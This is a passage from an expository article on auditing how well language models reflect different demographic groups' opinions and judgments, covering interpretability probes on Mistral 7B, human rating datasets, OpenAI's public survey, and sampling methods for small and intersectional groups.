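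Patching head 16 alone never reliably moved answers toward those of the target group. For race and religion, it moved answers away from the target group's on average, and it did worse than patching a random head in all 12 pairs. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) also gives reason to doubt that a few components control how a model treats a group. In three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, information about race and ethnicity was widely distributed, and a small set of neurons could not fully explain or control biased behavior.

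Robbani concludes that a model can have a good map of groups without using it. The evidence is suggestive but limited, because twelve pairs are too few to rule out modest effects and patching one layer can miss information that several layers carry. Another possible explanation for education and income is that little of the map was left to use when the model answered, since the table shows that it nearly disappeared once the prompt contained a question. Robbani responds that the weakened maps don't predict where patching works either, but six combinations of traits are too few to settle this.

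### Closer to the survey, but blind to the groups

Robbani also fitted probes to predict groups' answers. A probe that used only head 16's 128 numbers came 21 to 31 percent closer to the survey than the model's own answers did. But a simple baseline did better than any probe. It ignored the group and predicted the average real answer of the other groups to the same question. For groups defined by age and party, the average distances from the survey were:

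| Source of the prediction | Distance from real answers |
|---|---|
| The model's option probabilities | 0.300 |
| A probe | 0.211 |
| Average real answer of the other groups | 0.133 |

The probes also recovered very little of how the groups ranked on individual questions. The correlation between predicted and real rankings ranged from −0.05 to 0.07 for head 16, and from 0.06 to 0.11 for the model's own answers. Because of sampling error in the survey, even a perfect method could reach only 0.81 to 0.86.

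Predictions of groups' opinions can become much more accurate without distinguishing between the groups. Suppose 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another support a policy. A model that answers 85 percent for both is off by 35 points on average. A probe that predicts 50 percent for both is off by only 10, but it still doesn't show which group is more supportive.

Robbani's probes could achieve this kind of improvement without telling groups apart. Each test left one group out of the training data but kept the other groups' answers to the same questions, so the probe could learn roughly how Americans in general answer each question. Testing on new questions would remove this shortcut, but researchers would still need to compare the probe with a prediction that ignores the group. Jahanparast and colleagues report an improvement of 50 to 59 percent over the models' outputs, but this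 comparison doesn't by itself show how much of the gain comes from telling groups apart.

### How far these results carry

Even if an audit finds that a model gives every group nearly the same answer, the model may still encode how the groups differ. Recovering this information with a probe does not make the answers more representative for users, who never see the activations. Experiments on a model's internals can therefore change how auditors explain a measured gap, but the size of the gap stays the same.

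Developers may try to close gaps in representation by fine-tuning models on survey answers. Robbani suggests that this may teach a model what it already encodes, which could explain poor results on new surveys. However, *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025), which introduced SubPOP, reports strong generalization.

There is stronger evidence for the map than for the claim that the model fails to use it. Robbani found similar maps in Qwen3 8B and in two versions of it trained further to simulate people, again except for groups defined by race and religion. But the patching experiments cover only Mistral 7B.

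Mistral's answers may be a poor guide to those of larger models. In the census study, small base models gave similar option probabilities whatever the question, so it is unsurprising that changing the group had little effect on Mistral. Replacing the identity moved an instruction-tuned version's answers by 3.9 percent of their error, only slightly more than the base model's 3.2 percent on the same questions. But in Wang, Shan and Ku's tests, the answers of some larger models, including the hosted GPT-6.1 Terra, varied between groups far more than those of three models of Mistral's size.

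Tuning may also change which way a group label shifts a model's answers. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, had 23 open-weight models make subjective judgments, such as whether a text is offensive. Adding demographic profiles to the prompt moved the models' judgments toward those of majority groups and away from those of minority groups. The researchers compared base and tuned models and identified instruction tuning as a possible cause.

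Outsiders cannot probe or patch most large hosted models because the companies do not release the weights. If the provider reveals option probabilities, outsiders can still compare them with the percentages the model states, as Liu and colleagues did with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Otherwise, they have to use sampled answers instead.

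## Judgments by members of the groups, and the groups that studies miss

Most audits rely on polls about subjects such as guns and religion, not chatbots. An auditor can instead ask members of a group to rate a model's replies, or to judge the same texts as the model. The auditor then doesn't have to guess how a person's view of gun laws relates to the reply they would want. But the method requires enough raters from every group, and they are hard to find when the group is small.

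### Politeness and offensiveness

Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, had nine models rate how offensive Reddit comments were and how polite emails were, from 1 to 5. The models ranged from small open-weight ones to GPT-4. The human ratings came from POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 judgments by a sample of Americans chosen to resemble the population. For each text and each group of raters, the researchers calculated

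error = |model's rating − group's average rating|

On politeness, all nine models were closer to White raters than to Black or Asian raters. Their average error was 0.07 to 0.27 points larger for Black raters than for White raters, and 0.11 to 0.21 points larger for Asian raters. On offensiveness, six models were significantly closer to White than to Black raters, two showed no clear difference, and one, Tulu2 7B, was closer to Black raters. Gender made little difference; five models were closer to women on politeness, but by less than 0.07 points.

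Part of the racial gap may come from the small number of Black and Asian raters. Of the 1,500 Reddit comments, 497 had no Black rater and 792 had no Asian rater, so most of the remaining averages for these groups probably came from only one or two people. Sampling error increases the measured distance in such cases regardless of the group's actual views, as it does for the small religious groups in OpinionQA.

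For example, suppose Black and White Americans have the same views of a comment, individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, and the model predicts the true average exactly. Its error will average 0.80 when measured against one Black rater and 0.33 when measured against the average of six White raters. If the model is a full point off the true average, the gap between the two errors shrinks to 0.16, which is still about as large as many of the gaps in the study. The regression adjusted for differences between texts but not for the number of raters.

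Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, checked the pattern in 219,359 ratings from five datasets, including POPQUORN. When they correlated ratings by GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with each group's averages, only the gap between White and Black raters had the same direction in all five datasets. These correlations have the same weakness, since an average of only one or two ratings correlates less well with anything.

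Their regression on individual ratings avoids it. The models gave exactly the same rating as a person about 60 percent of the time. The estimated rate was roughly 2 percentage points lower for Black raters than for White raters, and 4 points lower for Asian raters. The racial gap therefore seems real but small, and which group fares worst depends on the method.

Alipour and colleagues also found that the difficulty of a text and a rater's general sensitivity to offense explained much more than race or gender did. But groups may differ in sensitivity. If Black raters find racist comments more offensive than White raters do, adjusting for sensitivity removes part of the difference an auditor wants to measure.

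The groups whose answers models match best can vary with the kind of judgment. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on what counts as reasonable in law, such as a reasonable interest rate. Across 25 questions, the models answered somewhat more like older, white, male and more educated respondents. In OpinionQA, by contrast, people over 65 were among the groups whose answers differed most from those of most models.

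### Naming the group in the prompt

Sun and colleagues also asked the models to predict a particular group's ratings, for example how offensive "a Black person" would find a comment. The next table shows how many models had a significant change in error for the named group.

| Group named | Offensiveness: smaller error | Offensiveness: larger error | Politeness: smaller error | Politeness: larger error |
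|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8 of 9 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Black | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Asian | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

This comparison is fairer than the previous one because it measures each model's two errors against the same human ratings. Naming the group did not reliably help. For offensiveness, it helped most often with White raters, whom the models already matched best, so some of the improvement may come from the new wording rather than knowledge of the group.

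Refusals make some of these results hard to interpret. GPT-3.5 failed to give a valid offensiveness rating for 1.3 percent of comments when the prompt named no group, 23 percent when it named a White person, and 71 percent when it named a Black person. Its apparent improvement for Black raters is therefore based on fewer than a third of the comments. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that adding more attributes to the prompt can reduce a model's agreement with human raters.

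### Ratings of whole conversations

In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 models for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Each participant chose the topics, saw replies from up to four models and scored them on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Many of the 8,011 conversations were about abortion, religion and the Israel–Palestine conflict, because the researchers asked participants to have some conversations about values and some about controversial subjects.

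The models are now obsolete, but the results show how much a model's ranking depends on who rates it. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since rankings from samples of 100 people were noisy.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting 100 Americans choose one model for everybody. A model chosen by 100 white people suited the population as a whole at least as well as one chosen by a representative sample of 100, but it suited non-white people worse. A developer who looked only at the average would have missed this. No single model could satisfy most people, since even the most popular one had only a 45 percent chance of being a participant's first choice among the replies shown.

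Two later collections are much larger. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 models in pairs. They found that age divided people most. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a Mistral model, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those 55 or over. In the UK, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. All three researchers work for the recruitment platform Prolific, which benefits if developers conclude that they need more varied raters.

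For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) first surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The team, mostly at Meta, wrote 60 everyday requests and offered four replies to each. One was the default reply from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and the others expressed different values, such as traditional, secular, or a balance of the two. Someone who mentions a loss might get a reply about the comfort of faith or one that says only that healing takes time.

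People within each country disagreed widely about which values they preferred, but the overall patterns were similar across the five countries. The two main value scales came from work on the World Values Survey, where the same scales clearly separate countries. Countries that differ in their survey answers may therefore not differ in what their people want from everyday replies.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the replies of 21 models, in English, matched the preferences of only 41 percent of people. That figure probably understates how well the models match people's preferences, because the main analysis left out every choice of the default reply. Participants chose the default 61 percent of the time in the United States, 53 percent in Italy, 51 percent in France, 45 percent in Brazil and 35 percent in India. Random choice would have produced 25 percent. The researchers excluded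 the default because it usually leaned toward secular or self-expressive values, so including it gave that side two of the four replies.

The team then built Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the same replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare judgments across groups directly. In PRISM, people chose their own topics, so a difference between groups' judgments may partly reflect what they talked about.

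### A developer's survey

Developers have begun to ask the public how models should respond. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants ranked four replies to prompts on sensitive subjects. A version of GPT-5 ranked the same replies according to OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and agreed with the participants about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI changed parts of the Model Spec as a result and rejected or postponed other proposals.

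The 80 percent figure is an average over all participants. OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements to later research. If a group making up 5 percent of participants agreed with the document only half the time and everyone else agreed 82 percent of the time, the average would still be 80 percent. OpenAI has released the data, so outsiders can look for such groups, although a group of that size would include only 50 of the 1,000 participants.

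### What ratings add and what they miss

Ratings measure reactions to things that opinion surveys leave out, such as tone, length and refusals. Kirk and colleagues found that refusals lowered a reply's score. Raters can also reject a reply that agrees with them. A conservative, for example, may prefer a fair summary of both sides to a reply that argues the conservative side, so a high rating doesn't show that a model reflects the rater's opinions.

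People can choose only among the replies they see. When Zhang and colleagues drew four replies independently from one model, 15 percent of the sets, on average, included one that expressed traditional values. Asking the model to write four replies with diverse values raised this to 60 percent. A study that uses independently sampled replies could therefore mistake religious users' lack of alternatives for satisfaction.

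Ordinary conversations also seldom raise the problems an auditor may care about most. In Petrova and colleagues' study, 65 percent of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety ended in a tie, compared with 10 percent of those on the overall winner. Raters may reward a reply that is pleasant but false. People who rate replies to their own questions also never see how the model describes their group to others.

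Free-text answers can reveal wishes that fixed choices miss, but they tend to be brief. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined what PRISM participants wrote when asked how an AI should behave. Their answers averaged 40 words, and the study treats them as first thoughts rather than considered positions.

### Who gets studied

All these methods can cover only the groups that researchers choose to include. *Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 211 papers, all available before December 2024, on how well language models represent demographic groups. It classified the conclusions of 29 percent of the papers as positive, 34 percent as partly positive and 32 percent as negative, while the other 5 percent reached no conclusion.

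| Population studied | Papers | Share with a positive conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| None defined | 75 | 45% |
| United States, stated | 54 | 22% |
| United States, implied by categories such as "Republican" | 34 | 14% |
| Other particular populations, such as Indians | 39 | 23% |
| The whole world | 9 | 11% |

More than a third of the papers don't specify a target population, even implicitly. These papers account for over half of the positive conclusions. Sen and colleagues conclude that the field overestimates how representative models are.

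Part of the pattern comes from their counting rule, which classed a paper as positive if it proposed a way to reduce bias and found that the method worked. Many of the papers with no defined population are of this kind. Researchers who propose such methods may well think that ordinary models represent people badly, so the 29 percent overstates how many researchers consider current models representative.

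The gaps in reporting are harder to justify. Gender and race were the most studied attributes, but only 22 percent of the papers included any gender other than male and female. On average, 38 percent of the papers that studied an attribute did not list the groups they used. Among papers with positive conclusions about race, 47 percent did not list the racial groups, compared with 9 percent of those with negative conclusions. Without that list, readers cannot tell whether a paper tested Native Americans or only Black and White people.

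### Why small groups disappear

Researchers often leave out small groups because they have too few respondents. Sun and colleagues excluded Hispanic and non-binary raters for this reason. For a group of *n* randomly chosen people who are evenly split on a question, the 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.25 / *n*)

A simple random sample of 5,000 people gives these margins:

| Group's share of the population | Expected members in the sample | Margin of error |
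|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | 3.1 points |
| 5% | 250 | 6.2 points |
| 1% | 50 | 13.9 points |

If a survey finds 50 percent support in the 1 percent group, actual support could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 64 percent. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points would take 384 members of the group, and a simple random sample would need about 38,400 people to include that many.

Mistakes in recording who belongs to a group also distort results more when the group is small. Suppose a survey of 5,000 people includes 50 members of a group, and 1 percent of the other 4,950 mark themselves as members by mistake. About 50 outsiders are then counted with the 50 real members. If 80 percent of the real members and 40 percent of those outsiders support a policy, the group's measured support will be about 60 percent instead of 80.

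Real datasets have even smaller groups. Indigenous people make up 0.3 percent of Community Alignment's 703 Brazilian participants, or about two people. The problem also arises when researchers sort texts by the group they concern. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) compares a model's judgments of replies to hate speech with human judgments. One comparison uses only 16 pairs of replies concerning immigrants and 28 concerning Jews, and the paper warns that these estimates are less reliable.

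### Ways to reach more members

The most direct remedy is oversampling, which means deliberately recruiting more members of a small group than its share of the population. A survey of 5,000 could include 500 members of the 1 percent group and 4,500 other people. The group's margin of error falls from 13.9 to 4.4 points. To estimate the opinion of the whole population, the researcher gives each member a weight of 0.1 and everyone else a weight of 1.1, which restores the group to 1 percent of the total. The unequal weights reduce the effective sample size for the whole population to

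(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*² = 5,000² / 5,450 ≈ 4,590

The margin of error for the whole population rises only from 1.39 to 1.45 points, and the estimate for the group becomes usable. Petrova and colleagues used a similar design, recruiting 22 groups in roughly equal numbers, with 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons for each, and then weighting the results to match the census.

Finding group members is the expensive part. Without a list of them, a researcher has to screen about 50,000 people to find 500 who belong to a group that makes up 1 percent of the population. Recruitment companies that already know their panelists' traits make this cheaper, but they can supply only people who have joined their panels.

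Researchers can also pool several waves of a survey. Five yearly surveys of 5,000 people each would include about 250 members of the 1 percent group, for a margin of error of 6.2 points. This works if each wave reaches different people and opinions stay fairly stable. If support rises from 40 to 60 percent over the five years, the pooled figure of about 50 percent reflects opinion in the middle of the period and understates current support.

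A targeted sample recruits members of a group through places where they are easy to find, such as churches, clinics or community organizations. It may be the only affordable way to reach a very small group. But the people found there may differ from the rest of the group, and the margin of error does not account for that. Recruiting more people from the same place narrows the margin of error but does not make the sample more representative.

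People who are recruited may also be unable to take part. Zhang and colleagues ran a second wave aimed at groups the first had missed, yet only 8 percent of their French participants were 55 or over. Many people of that age had trouble with the software and needed help by video call. The instructions were in English, which probably excluded many less educated people outside the United States. The team built smaller subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance them by education.

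### Fixed categories and combined identities

Even a study with a large sample can miss a group if its questionnaire has no category for it. Community Alignment divides French participants only into immigrants and non-immigrants, and Indian participants into Indo-Aryan, Dravidian and other. Its ethnicity data therefore cannot be used to test whether French people of North African descent differ from other people born in France, or whether Dalits differ from other Indians. The researchers had few alternatives because official statistics on ethnicity are limited or missing in both countries. PRISM instead let people describe their ethnicity and religion in their own words. PRISM's researchers sorted these descriptions into broad categories for analysis, but others can sort them differently.

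Combined identities can also disappear in the statistics. Petrova and colleagues estimate how much a given kind of rater likes a model as

overall skill + (age adjustment + ethnicity adjustment + politics adjustment) / √3

The formula adds a separate adjustment for each trait, so it assumes that the difference between Black and White raters is the same at every age. If older Black people disliked a model that younger Black people and older White people liked, the formula would spread that dislike over all Black raters and all older raters. Audits of climate opinions have found an error about women that depends on race, which an additive formula would miss.

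Testing for such a pattern takes many more people. In a survey of 1,600 respondents, divided equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men, the difference between women and men would have a margin of error of 4.9 points. The difference between the gender gap among Black people and that among White people would have a margin of 9.8 points, because it combines four averages from 400 people each. Reducing that margin to 4.9 points would take 6,400 respondents, or more if the four groups were unequal in size.
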